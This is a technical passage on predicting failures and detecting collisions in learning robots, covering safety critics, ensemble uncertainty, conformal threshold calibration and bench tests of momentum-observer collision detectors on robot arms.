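Suppose the bin arm takes ten steps per second and jams against the wall at the end of a 100-step run. With H = 10, the last ten steps are labeled 1 and the first ninety 0, so the classifier can learn to give about one second of warning. Kahn and colleagues looked three half-second steps ahead for the drone, at a target speed of 1.6 m/s, and four for the car, at 1.2 m/s. Both horizons cover 2.4 m of travel at those speeds. A longer horizon allows earlier alarms but makes the labels less informative, because an arm five seconds before a jam may look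 like an arm five seconds before a successful lift.

Including the commands lets the program compare plans. For the same image, the classifier can assign a high risk to a steep descent near the corner and a low risk to a descent in the middle of the bin. Without the commands, it could only average over what the policy had done next in similar situations.

The labels also depend on how people ran the trials. On the real drone, a pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and the program counted each takeover as a collision, so the classifier learned partly to predict the pilot's decisions.

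Failures are usually rare in the data. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) collected 20,000 steps of a simulated arm pulling a block out from among others, and only 363 contained a violation, such as a toppled block. A classifier that always output "safe" would be right for 98% of the steps. Labelling by horizon gives the rare class more examples. If every violation ended its run, a horizon of ten steps would give up to 3,630 steps the label 1, though these would still come from only 363 failures.

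### The safety critic

A program can label a step for the classifier only after it has seen what happened in the next H steps. A safety critic, which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained with reinforcement learning, needs only one step at a time. Its score satisfies the equation

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the current state and a is the action under consideration. c is 1 if s already violates the safety rule and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − c) removes the rest of the equation after a violation, because the run ends there. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the policy would choose in it. E is the average over everything that might happen next, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to violations further ahead.

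The score is 1 in a state of violation and γⁿ in a state n steps before a certain violation. If several futures are possible, the score is the average of these values, and futures without a violation count as zero.

The score therefore combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen. With γ = 0.9, a violation certain to happen 11 steps ahead gives 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31, while a 50% chance of a violation 4 steps ahead gives 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.33. A threshold of 0.32 would trigger an alarm for the possible violation but not yet for the certain one. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that if γ is 1, the score is simply the probability of a future violation.

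To train the critic, the program takes a recorded step, computes the right-hand side of the equation with the network's current scores, and adjusts the network to bring the left-hand side closer to that value. This spreads information about a jam backwards. The score for the last step before the jam moves towards 0.9, then the score for the step before that moves towards 0.81, and so on.

This also lets the critic combine pieces of different runs. Suppose one run goes from a high approach to a tilted grasp and ends safely, while another starts with the tilted grasp and ends in a jam. The critic can raise the score of the high approach even though no recorded run led from there to a jam. Errors spread in the same way, so a wrong score for the tilted grasp distorts the score of every state that leads to it. As a precaution, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained two critics and used the higher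 score.

### How the discount and the threshold set lead time

If a violation is certain to occur n steps ahead, a critic with threshold ε raises an alarm when γⁿ > ε. The earliest possible alarm therefore comes at the largest whole number of steps n for which

n < ln ε / ln γ.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both values for each task. Their settings imply the following limits for a critic that has learned its scores exactly:

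| Task | γ | Threshold | Earliest alarm before a certain violation | Smallest chance of a violation on the next step that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 steps | 38% |
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 30% |
| Extracting a block | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 41% |
| Extracting a block near a moving arm | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps | 29% |
| Avoiding obstacles on a real robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 9% |

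These are the settings for the two block tasks when the recovery policy planned its actions with a learned model of the robot's motion.

The simple navigation task and the real robot have the same lead time for a violation that is certain to happen, but the real robot's critic responds to much smaller risks. The threshold is a poor measure of how cautious a detector is unless γ is also known.

Whether a few steps are enough depends on the robot. If an arm needs 0.25 s to react and brake and runs at ten steps per second, the alarm must come at least three steps before the unsafe state, but the maze settings would give only two steps of warning.

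Raising γ gives earlier alarms, but it also raises the scores of states where nothing is about to go wrong. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of a violation at every step, with no end to the run. The score is then

0.01·γ / (1 − 0.99·γ),

which is 0.08 for γ = 0.9, 0.50 for γ = 0.99 and 1 for γ = 1. With γ at 1, every state looks equally doomed, because a violation is bound to happen eventually. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they plotted their critics as maps. A higher γ made the score rise more gradually on the way to an obstacle, but too high a γ spread the risk over so much of the map that safe and unsafe places became hard to tell apart.

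Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, tried to remove the effect of discounting. In their method, a high value means safety. The robot receives up to one point for each safe step and a penalty for entering the unsafe region. With γ = 0.9, a state that is safe forever is worth up to 10 points. If a state leads unavoidably to a violation 30 steps later, discounting shrinks a fixed penalty of 10 to 0.4, while the safe steps before the violation are worth up to 9.6. That state's value is therefore about 9.2, close to that of the safe one.

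Sue and colleagues instead use a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), where t is the number of steps since the episode began. At step 30 this is about 236, and discounting brings it back to 10. The value of the doomed state falls to about −0.4, and a threshold of zero separates it from the safe one. But the penalty grows quickly, to about 380,000 at step 100, so they had to limit episode length. The zero threshold also works only when the values are exact. Because a real network is imperfect, they start at zero and raise the threshold until the robot behaves safely, which again requires tuning.

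Srinivasan and colleagues chose γ and the threshold during pre-training, where failures do little harm, because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe.

### The score describes one policy

The critic's equation averages over a′, the policy's next action, so the score is a forecast for that policy and may be wrong for another.

Suppose the gripper is five steps above the rim of the bin. From there, an early, mostly random policy hits the rim half the time, and the trained policy hits it 1% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the correct scores are about 0.30 and 0.006. If half of the critic's data came from each policy, its score would settle near 0.15. A threshold of 0.1 would then stop the trained policy even though it is almost safe there.

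Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the critic needs examples of failure, which mostly come from bad policies, but that those examples make it too pessimistic about good ones. They therefore train the critic on recent runs in which it has already blocked the riskiest actions. They prove that the discounted risk stays below the threshold throughout later training. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that its data cover every state and action the robot will meet later, and that a safe action always exists. In practice, when every action their program samples scores above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest score, which may still be dangerous.

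Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on the combined behaviour of the task policy and the recovery policy. The score of a proposed action therefore estimates the discounted chance of a violation if the robot takes that action and the recovery policy takes over whenever necessary afterwards. This is a learned counterpart of Kiemel and Kröger's test of whether the robot could still brake after the next step. But a better recovery policy lowers the scores, which delays the alarm. With a perfect recovery policy and a perfect critic, the alarm would come at the last moment when recovery was still possible, leaving no margin for a sensor delay absent from the training data.

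### Separate networks and resampled data

A single network produces a score for any input, including images unlike its training data. Kahn and colleagues warn that a single classifier may therefore rate an unfamiliar, dangerous place as safe. Training the network to output a variance with its prediction does not solve this, because it learns the variance from the same data. It can learn that wet objects slip half the time, but it has no examples that show how wrong it will be about objects absent from that data.

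An ensemble uses several networks to estimate model uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues used a version called bootstrapping, in which the program creates a separate data set for each network by drawing examples at random from the original data until the new set is the same size. It puts each example back after drawing it, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. It then trains the networks separately, starting each from different random weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the outputs spread around the average, is the estimate of model uncertainty.

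For a large data set, each new set leaves out about 37% of the original examples. If the data contain a single example of a certain kind of crash, there is about an 89% chance that some of five networks train on it and others do not. The networks are then likely to disagree about similar situations. If the data contain thousands of similar examples, every network trains on many of them and the outputs tend to agree.

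Resampling creates less disagreement among the networks if one crash supplies many examples. With a horizon of ten steps, one jam produces ten overlapping stretches with the label 1. A network has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of training on none of them. All five networks will almost certainly train on the jam, so any disagreement must come mainly from their different starting weights. Resampling whole runs instead of stretches would avoid this.

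Disagreement can also be low when the risk is high. If an object slips out of the gripper half the time and the data contain many such attempts, all five networks should output a probability near 50%. Their disagreement would be close to zero, so a detector that used only disagreement would miss the danger.

Running separate networks takes computing time. In simulation, Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks and compared 190 possible motions at each step, which requires at least 9,500 evaluations per step. On the real robots they used only five networks because the robots needed the answer in time. They caution that a small number of networks often gives inaccurate estimates of uncertainty. If the outputs follow a bell curve, an estimate of their spread from five networks is typically off by about a third, compared with about a tenth for 50.

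Dropout is a substitute for an ensemble that takes less computation to train, because it requires only one network. During training, the program switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, a common way to stop a network from memorizing its data. To estimate uncertainty, the program keeps doing this while the robot is running. It evaluates the same input several times with different units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Each evaluation still takes time. According to Kahn and colleagues, dropout underestimates the uncertainty, and they combined it with bootstrapping.

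### A cautious collision score

Kahn and colleagues turn the outputs into a deliberately pessimistic probability:

cautious risk = L(mean + λ × standard deviation).

The mean and the standard deviation refer to the outputs before the logistic function, and engineers choose λ to set the degree of caution.

Suppose five networks give the outputs −6, −5, −4, −5 and +4 for a planned descent into the bin. Four of them put the risk below 2%, and one puts it at 98%. The mean is −3.2, which corresponds to a risk of 4%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 66.8, so the population standard deviation is √(66.8/5) ≈ 3.66. With λ = 1, the cautious risk is

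L(−3.2 + 3.66) = L(0.46) ≈ 61%.

A single network that disagrees with the other four thus raises the risk from 4% to 61%. The result depends strongly on λ, with λ = 0.5 giving 20% and λ = 2 giving 98%. Some programs divide by four instead of five when calculating the standard deviation, which raises the result for the same outputs from 61% to 71%.

The logistic function hides differences between very low risks, which is the reason for working with the outputs before it is applied. Outputs of −4 and −14 are far apart, but the corresponding probabilities, 1.8% and 0.0001%, differ by less than two percentage points, so two networks that disagree strongly could appear to agree.

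Kahn and colleagues multiply the score by the square of the robot's speed to get a penalty, and the robot chooses the motion with the lowest total penalty. High uncertainty therefore slows the robot rather than triggering a stop, so that the collisions it learns from are gentle.

### Five models that are wrong together

Now suppose someone has left a sheet of clear plastic over the bin, and the training data contain nothing like it. The camera image looks almost the same as one of an open bin. The five networks output −5.2, −5.1, −5.0, −4.9 and −4.8. The mean is −5 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The plain risk is 0.67% and the cautious risk is 0.77%, so the arm descends at full speed into the plastic.

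Resampling cannot prevent this, because the plastic sheet appears nowhere in the old data. The networks have the same gaps in their data and usually the same structure, and they may all have learned the same shortcut, such as treating everything that looks empty as empty. Increasing λ hardly helps, since the cautious risk would be only about 2.7% even at λ = 10.

Disagreement among an ensemble's models is evidence that a situation is unfamiliar, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is safe. Kahn and colleagues claim only that an ensemble is more likely than a single classifier to be uncertain in new surroundings, and experiments are needed to measure how much more likely.

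### Minimum, mean or maximum

Another way of using an ensemble is to compare each model's value with the threshold. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, did this with a value that measures how well a reset policy could bring the robot back to its starting position. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the value is roughly the chance that the reset will succeed. A low value therefore means danger, whereas for a collision risk or a safety critic a high value means danger. This reverses the roles of the minimum and the maximum:

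| Rule | The alarm sounds when | Reset value (low = danger) | Collision risk (high = danger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | at least one model is past the threshold | compare the minimum | compare the maximum |
| Realist | the average is past the threshold | compare the mean | compare the mean |
| Optimistic | all models are past the threshold | compare the maximum | compare the minimum |

Suppose five reset values for a proposed push are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.20, and the threshold is 0.5. The minimum is 0.20, so the pessimistic rule stops the push. The mean is 0.71 and the maximum is 0.90, so the realist and optimistic rules allow it. Eysenbach and colleagues expected optimistic aborts to allow more exploration but require more manual resets, and pessimistic aborts to require fewer resets but possibly prevent the robot from exploring.

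Suppose each of the five models raises a false alarm in 2% of safe runs and misses 20% of failures. If their errors were independent, the pessimistic rule would raise false alarms in 9.6% of safe runs and miss 0.03% of failures. The optimistic rule would almost never raise a false alarm but would miss 67% of failures. Models that share training data make many of the same errors, so the real differences between the rules are smaller. If the models were identical, all three rules would give the same result.

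The number of models also affects the pessimistic rule. If the models' values follow a bell curve, the most pessimistic of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, and the most pessimistic of 50 is 2.2. Adding models without changing the threshold therefore makes the detector more cautious, even if the new models add no information.

### Gaussian processes and other measures of unfamiliarity

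An early method called PILCO estimates uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to all the smooth curves that could have produced the data (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015, *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*). PILCO uses a formula to average over infinitely many plausible models of the robot's motion. It does not train an ensemble of networks, although Ibarz and colleagues cite it as an example of estimating uncertainty with an ensemble.

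The formula makes the uncertainty grow with distance from the data. Take the simplest case, with a single recorded step, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. At a distance d from that step, the variance of the prediction is

1 − e^(−d²) / 1.01,

where d is in units of a length that the method estimates from the data. The standard deviation is 0.10 at the recorded step itself, 0.80 one unit away and almost exactly 1 three units away. The uncertainty rises like this on every side of the data, which nothing in the training of five neural networks guarantees. However, it is only as good as the estimated length. If that length is too large, the model will be confident about states that have little in common with the recorded ones.

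In PILCO, Deisenroth and colleagues use the uncertainty to predict a policy's results over many steps and improve the policy before the robot tries it. PILCO is also not a detector, because no part of it raises an alarm. Its inputs are quantities such as positions and speeds, whereas Kahn and colleagues chose neural networks because they wanted to work directly with camera images.

To measure unfamiliarity in camera images, Römer and colleagues use a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. The second network can match these arbitrary outputs only for inputs similar to its training data, so a large mismatch indicates an unfamiliar input. Both networks take as input the policy's internal summary of the image, which leaves out some details that do not affect the robot's actions.

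Their predictor also samples a batch of actions from the policy and measures how scattered they are. The standard deviation would be a misleading measure because it can fall when some of the actions become unsafe. If a policy has learned to pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left or right, and half of the sampled actions go each way, the standard deviation is 10 cm, although the policy is behaving exactly as in its demonstrations. If the actions instead spread evenly over ten positions from 9 cm left to 9 cm right, so that some lead straight into the obstacle, the standard deviation falls to 5.7 cm.

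Römer and colleagues therefore sort the proposals into bins and compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly they fill the bins. It is 0.69 for the clear choice between left and right and 2.30 for the ten scattered positions, so the more worrying case gets the higher score. Entropy does not measure whether the policy's choice is good, so a policy that always proposes the same wrong action has an entropy of zero.

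### Conformal calibration

None of these scores has a natural threshold, but conformal calibration sets one from held-out runs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the general method. Most robot monitors use a version that needs only successful runs.

Suppose engineers have 30 successful runs of the bin arm that they did not use for training, and they want false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs. They compute the detector's score throughout each run, keep the highest value and sort the 30 peak scores from smallest to largest. With n runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the peak score at position

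k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈31 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈27.9⌉ = 28,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is thus the 28th smallest peak score, which is the third largest.

If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 30, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top three places, which has a probability of 3/31, or 9.7%. This result holds for any distribution of scores, even if the detector is poor.

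The n + 1 in the formula matters when there are few runs. Taking the 90th percentile of 30 runs would select the 27th smallest score and allow false alarms in 4/31 (12.9%) of runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses such an uncorrected percentile, so it describes its error level as approximate.

The formula also requires at least 9 runs for a 10% target, 19 for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With fewer, it gives a position beyond the end of the list. Engineers would need at least 49 successful runs to reach the 2.0% limit that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated for alarms that reset the scene.

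Each run contributes only its peak, so the bound applies to whole runs, regardless of how many checks a run contains or how strongly they are correlated. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gets the same kind of bound by adding up a score over the run. The total can only rise, so once it crosses the threshold it stays above it, and the proof only has to cover the final value.

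### Thresholds that change during a run

A single threshold can be too high for most of a run. If the score normally reaches 0.6 when the fingers close but stays below 0.1 during the approach, a threshold of 0.65 misses a very unusual score of 0.4 during the approach. Römer and colleagues therefore set the threshold at each time step to the average score of successful runs at that step, plus a margin. *SAFE* (2025), which monitors vision-language-action models, uses a similar method. The bound still covers the whole run because the margin is calibrated to keep a successful run below the threshold at every step with the desired probability.

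This flexibility requires more data because Römer and colleagues use one part of the calibration runs for the average and another for the margin. If they split 30 runs equally and applied the formula above to the 15 that set the margin, they would have to use the largest of the 15 deviations. A threshold that changes over time also depends on runs having a similar pace. If the arm waits two seconds longer than usual before closing its fingers, the normal rise in the score comes after the threshold has fallen, which may cause a false alarm.

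If two detectors are combined so that both scores must cross their thresholds, false alarms cannot be more frequent than for either score alone, but if one crossing is enough, the two false-alarm rates can add up. To keep the total at or below 10%, engineers could limit each detector to 5%. With 30 runs, the formula would set each detector's threshold at its largest peak score.

### What the bound assumes

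The 10% is an average over all the sets of 30 runs that engineers might have recorded, and any one set may be unusually calm or eventful. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) states that once the calibration runs are fixed, the true rate is a random quantity that follows a beta distribution. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), a biology paper, gives the formula. For 30 runs and a 10% target, the share of successful runs without an alarm follows Beta(28, 3).

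This distribution implies a 41% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%, and a 4% chance that it is above 20%. The rate lies between about 3% and 20% in nine out of ten cases. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* recommends about 1,000 calibration examples, which almost always keeps the rate between 8% and 12%. Getting that many examples is easy with stored cell data but takes days with a robot arm that needs a minute or two per run.

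The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), this fails on real robots because conditions and operators change, hardware wears out and sensors drift. During training, each policy update also changes how the robot behaves, and recording 30 new runs after every update would take up much of the training time.

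Finally, a bound on false alarms does not limit how many failures a detector misses. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. A detector that gave each run a random peak score would raise a false alarm in 9.7% of successful runs, as guaranteed, but it would also raise an alarm in only 9.7% of failing runs and miss about 90% of them.

### Bounding misses instead

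The same counting argument can limit misses if the calibration runs are failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tune a warning system so that it misses fewer than a chosen share ε of unsafe situations. They report in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that about 1/ε examples are enough.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a simple learned predictor. A person watches the robot and marks the states in which it has become unsafe. While the robot is running, the program raises an alarm when the distance from the current state to the nearest marked state falls below a threshold calculated from the marked states. With N marked states, the lowest miss rate the method can enforce is 1/(N + 1), so a 5% limit needs at least 19 marked states and a 1% limit at least 99.

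Engineers may care more about how often the robot fails without warning across all runs. If 20 out of 100 runs were unsafe, they can allow the detector to miss 10% of those and still keep failures without warning to about 2% of all runs. A stricter limit on misses enlarges the region around each marked state that triggers an alarm, so more safe runs cause false alarms. The method also depends on the judgement of the person who marked the states, because a miss is a case where that person would have raised the alarm and the program did not.

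Luo and colleagues' method includes a simulator of the robot and its surroundings, which reduces the need for real accidents but makes the result depend on the simulator's accuracy. Limiting misses also does not set a minimum lead time. An alarm one step before the jam counts as a success, even if the arm takes ten steps per second, needs 0.25 s to stop and would still hit the wall.

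## Bench tests of collision detection on robot arms

The delays calculated for the momentum observer assume a rigid arm and a push that begins at full strength. Bench tests instead use a real robot with a person or object in its way.

### How the tests work

In a typical test, the arm follows a programmed motion while an experimenter hits it, pushes it or blocks its path, often with a hand-held force sensor. The sensor records when each contact began and how hard it was, but the detector does not receive this signal. The detection delay is the time between the start of the contact and the alarm. In a clamping test, the robot closes on an object that cannot move away. To count false alarms, the experimenters also run the arm without touching it.

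Small tests can't rule out high error rates. If a detector catches ten hits out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, if the hits are independent). If it raises no false alarm in an hour, the true rate could be three per hour.

Researchers also count errors in different ways. Some count the contacts detected and others measure the share of contact time detected, so their rates are not comparable. If a push lasts two seconds and the alarm starts 0.1 s late and stops 0.3 s early, the detection rate for that push is 100% by the first method and 80% by the second.

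### Fixed thresholds on an arm with torque sensors

Haddadin and colleagues tested the momentum observer on a lightweight arm with a torque sensor in each joint. They set each threshold at 5% of the joint's maximum torque, which is 4 N·m at the elbow, and reported no false alarms anywhere in the arm's workspace.

In one experiment, a person blocked the arm with a hand while three of its joints were turning at up to 80 degrees per second. The residuals of two joints crossed their thresholds, and the arm came to rest in about 200 ms. A joint that slows steadily from 80 degrees per second to a stop in that time turns another 8 degrees, which moves a point half a metre from the joint by 7 cm.

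In a harsher experiment, the arm hit the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s. The contact lasted about 10 ms, and the alarm came about 5 ms after it began. An arm that takes around 200 ms to stop cannot soften the impact, so the alarm could only keep the arm from pushing on afterwards. Much of the delay arose because the arm's joints were less stiff than the dummy's head and flexed before the sensors registered the full force, and faster software would not remove this part of the delay.

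Haddadin and colleagues also measured how precisely the residuals locate a contact. They placed a 1 kg weight at six positions on the arm's hand while the arm was at rest, and the estimated positions were wrong by 0.4 to 1.2 cm. This precision could help the arm at the bin distinguish a touch on the gripper, which is often intended, from a touch on the forearm, which rarely is. In a related experiment, the arm carried a 2.4 kg mass that was missing from its model, so the weight appeared in the observer's output as an external force of about 24 N.

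### Fixed thresholds without torque sensors

Mohammad, Schappler and Ortmaier (2023), in *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots*, tested a robot whose three legs jointly move one platform. Its motors have no gearboxes, so friction is low and the motor current gives a fairly good estimate of torque. The force estimates were still wrong by up to 5 N in tests on the platform and by nearly 10 N in a check that included the legs, so the researchers set the collision threshold at 12 N.

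The obstacle was a soft traffic cone, and the robot moved at 0.4 to 0.9 m/s. When the platform hit the cone at 0.9 m/s, the alarm came within 10 ms and the force peaked at 80 N. This is close to the 8 ms that the filter equation gives for a constant force of 80 N at the gain used. Collisions with the legs took 20 to 27 ms to detect.

The slowest alarm, at 58 ms, came when two links clamped the cone between them. A faster-converging type of observer reduced this to 33 ms. Delay matters especially in clamping, because a trapped hand cannot move away while the force builds. These figures come from only four contacts, too few to establish a miss rate.

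Fixed thresholds remain common. *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (2025) describes a system that handles objects by touch and registers a collision when the residual exceeds a tuned threshold. Chen and colleagues found that their observer worked well in simulation, but its output depended heavily on posture on the real arm. A fixed threshold has to allow for the worst posture, which makes it insensitive in all the others.

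### Thresholds that move with speed or noise

A moving threshold rises when the residual is likely to be unreliable and falls afterwards. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (van Dam, Tulbure and colleagues, 2022) compared fixed and moving thresholds on a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. One moving threshold rose with joint speed, and another with the recent scatter of the force estimate. The researchers set each threshold to the lowest value that gave no misses or false alarms while the arm was moving.

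Moving thresholds triggered the alarm 14 ms earlier on average. In a separate comparison on the same robot, the momentum observer took about 160 ms to detect a contact, so the gain was roughly a tenth of that time. A filter that removed rapid changes from the force estimate caused part of the long delay.

van Dam and colleagues decided against moving thresholds because these were sensitive to their own tuning settings. They used three fixed thresholds instead, for standing, moving the arm and trotting, and saw no loss of performance. This works if the controller always knows which of the three the robot is doing. A policy in training may have no such clear modes, and a threshold that follows speed could suit it better, but the experiments did not include one.

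The main test had 416 contacts with forces of 5 to 165 N. The detector caught 99% of them, including every contact made while the robot stood or moved its arm. In some of these tests, the robot carried a load missing from its model, either 0.58 kg on the arm or up to 2 kg on the body. The detector still worked because its filter also removed slow changes, so the effect of a constant weight soon disappeared from the signal.

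That filter also suppresses contact forces that build up gradually, and van Dam and colleagues state that they assume fast-rising forces. A gripper that slowly tightens on a finger might therefore not trigger the alarm.

All of the misses occurred while the robot was trotting, which accounts for only 12 of the 416 contacts. The overall success rate, rounded to 99%, corresponds to three to six misses, or a quarter to a half of the contacts during trotting. The overall rate is high despite this because the robot was standing still for 82% of the contacts.

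### Learning the errors of the observer

Another way to lower the threshold is to predict the part of the residual that does not come from contact. Lim, Kim and Park did this in 2021 in *Momentum Observer-Based Collision Detection Using LSTM for Model Uncertainty Learning*, using a small neural network that processes a sequence of readings. They let a two-joint arm move for 90 minutes without touching anything and trained the network to reproduce the observer's output from the last second of joint positions and speeds. Because there was no contact, the network learned only friction and model error. During operation, the program subtracts the network's prediction from the observer's output, and the remainder should be due to contact.

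The network compensated for very poor models. The researchers halved the masses in the model, moved the centres of mass, and finally removed the model altogether, training a new network each time. The average prediction error at the first joint stayed at about 0.4 N·m, and in every case the detector caught all ten test collisions.

However, each network had trained on the same faulty model that it later corrected, so the test does not show what happens when the robot changes after training, for example by picking up a heavy object.

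In three collisions, the observer's alarm came between 1 ms before and 6 ms after an alarm based on a joint torque sensor. The researchers filtered the sensor's signal in the same way as the observer's, so these differences don't measure the delay from first contact. With their gain of 20 per second and threshold of 4.6 N·m, the filtered signal takes about 31 ms to reach the threshold after a sudden contact torque of 10 N·m.

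The network was least accurate near standstill, where its typical error at the first joint was 1.34 N·m, compared with 0.42 N·m during faster motion. This is because static friction can hold a joint still against a range of motor torques. The joint's position and speed are the same throughout that range, so no network can predict the torque from them. Lim and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for very slow motion, which would make the detector less sensitive when a person is trapped against a stationary arm.

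Dalla Libera, Tosello and colleagues (2019), in *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression*, trained a Gaussian process to predict the motor current of a six-joint industrial arm in the absence of contact. With the usual inputs, the prediction could be wrong for long periods while the arm was at rest, which was enough to cause false alarms. In one test, the arm returned to the same posture three times, and its first motor drew a different current each time.

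To address this, they added signals from the controller, including the current it requested and the gap between the commanded and actual motion. Unlike posture alone, these inputs indicate how hard the motor is working against friction. Training used 80,000 readings, or about 11 minutes of motion between 200 random points. The predictions remained good near standstill on a second set of motions that included new points and a slow circle. The evidence for collision detection is limited because a person pushed the arm only four times. All four pushes stood out clearly from the background, but the researchers did not set a threshold.

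### Learning from examples of contact

A network can also learn to recognise collisions directly. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Collision Detection for Industrial Collaborative Robots*, trained a network called CollisionNet on recorded collision signals. It determines from sensor signals whether a collision has occurred in one step, with no threshold to tune by hand. Lim and colleagues object that collecting collision data is dangerous and expensive, and that engineers cannot adjust the sensitivity of such a network after training.

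*Learning-Based Real-Time Detection of Robot Collisions Without Joint Torque Sensors* (2021) keeps the momentum observer, which computes the residual from motor currents and a model of the arm, but replaces the thresholds with a trained classifier. The classifier is either a convolutional neural network or a support vector machine, a simpler method that draws a boundary between two classes of data. Neither needs a friction model or a hand-tuned threshold for each joint. The tests on a six-joint industrial arm covered both sharp impacts and softer pushing, pulling and catching.

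In *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained seven networks to recognise taps, pushes and grabs from the joint sensors of a research arm. They used a glove containing pressure sensors to mark the true contacts. Across all tests, the networks missed 0.1 to 4.4% of contact and gave false alarms at rates of 2.2 to 8.4%. Average delays were 45 to 68 ms, excluding delays above 150 ms, which counted as errors.

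This study included a robot posture that was absent from the training data. One network that used raw signals had a false-alarm rate of 2.2% in a familiar posture and 6.9% in the new one. For a network that first split the signals into frequencies, the rate rose only from 3.7% to 4.6%. Signal preparation can therefore matter a great deal when conditions change. The contacts were touches that a person intended the robot to detect, and accidental contacts may produce different signals.

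### A cheap arm that measures only position

In a 2025 Amazon study, *Collision Detection for Low-Cost Robot Manipulators Using Probabilistic Residual Torque Modeling*, Shao, Singh and colleagues used much poorer hardware. Their arm has four joints, weighs 3.2 kg and reaches 63 cm. It has no torque sensors, and the detector cannot read the motor current. The only measurement is joint position, to the nearest 0.1 degrees. The observer uses the torque the controller requested in place of the actual motor torque.

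The model of the arm is inaccurate too. It comes from design drawings that leave out screws and simplify the motors, while on the real arm the cables run outside the links and drag on them. All of these errors end up in the residual.

Shao and colleagues do not try to correct the model. They run the arm through a 20-second motion without contact, in which every joint covers a wide range of positions and speeds. At each moment, they record the joint's speed and its residual as a point on a graph. They then describe the cloud of points with a Gaussian mixture model, which is a sum of several bell-shaped clusters:

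p(x) = w₁·N₁(x) + w₂·N₂(x) + … + w_K·N_K(x).

Here x is the pair of speed and residual. Each N is a two-dimensional bell curve with its own centre, width and tilt, and the weights w add up to 1. A standard algorithm fits the clusters to the recorded points. The number of clusters K is a compromise between a close fit and a simple model. While the arm is working, the program computes p for each joint and raises an alarm if any value falls below a threshold. A low p means that this combination of speed and residual was rare when nothing was touching the arm.

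Suppose a joint's normal residual is about +0.5 N·m when it turns forwards and −0.5 N·m when it turns backwards, both with a standard deviation of 0.1 N·m. A fixed limit on the size of the residual has to be about 0.8 N·m to avoid frequent false alarms. If a contact adds −0.7 N·m while the joint turns forwards, the residual becomes −0.2 N·m, which is far below the limit. But this is seven standard deviations from the normal residual at that speed, so p is tiny and the alarm sounds.

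A good friction formula would also catch this contact by subtracting the expected 0.5 N·m. On the real arm, though, the residual varied widely at any given speed, and on two joints its pattern suggested that friction differed between speeding up and slowing down. The formula gives only one expected residual for each speed, while the mixture also captures how much the residual varies at that speed.

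To test the detector, the researchers hit and pushed the arm with a hand-held force sensor for one minute, at several places along its links. The forces were 2 to 20 N and lasted 0.2 to 4 seconds. The arm followed a different motion from the one used for training. With each method's threshold set to catch 90% of the contact time, the results were:

| Method | Share of contact-free time with a false alarm |
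|---|---|
| Residual with a fixed threshold | 17% |
| Residual minus friction, from bench measurements of the motor | 14% |
| Residual minus friction, fitted to the 20-second recording | 14% |
| Gaussian mixture | 7% |

The mixture reduces errors but not the alarm delay, which was about 50 ms for every method because all of them use the same observer.

The comparison between methods is fair, since all four processed the same minute of data. The absolute rates are less reliable because the researchers chose the thresholds from the results of the same test, and new data might give worse figures. Even at 7%, the alarm would be on for about four seconds in every contact-free minute, and a robot that stopped each time would get little work done. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that such rates may be unacceptable for some uses. They also counted very light contacts, down to 1.5 N, and a detector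 that only had to catch harder contacts could use a less sensitive threshold.

The method has another weakness for robots that learn, because p depends on how common the speed was in the recording as well as on how normal the residual is for that speed. If a policy moves a joint faster than the 20-second motion did, p will be low even when nothing is touching the arm. The recording therefore has to cover every speed the policy may try.

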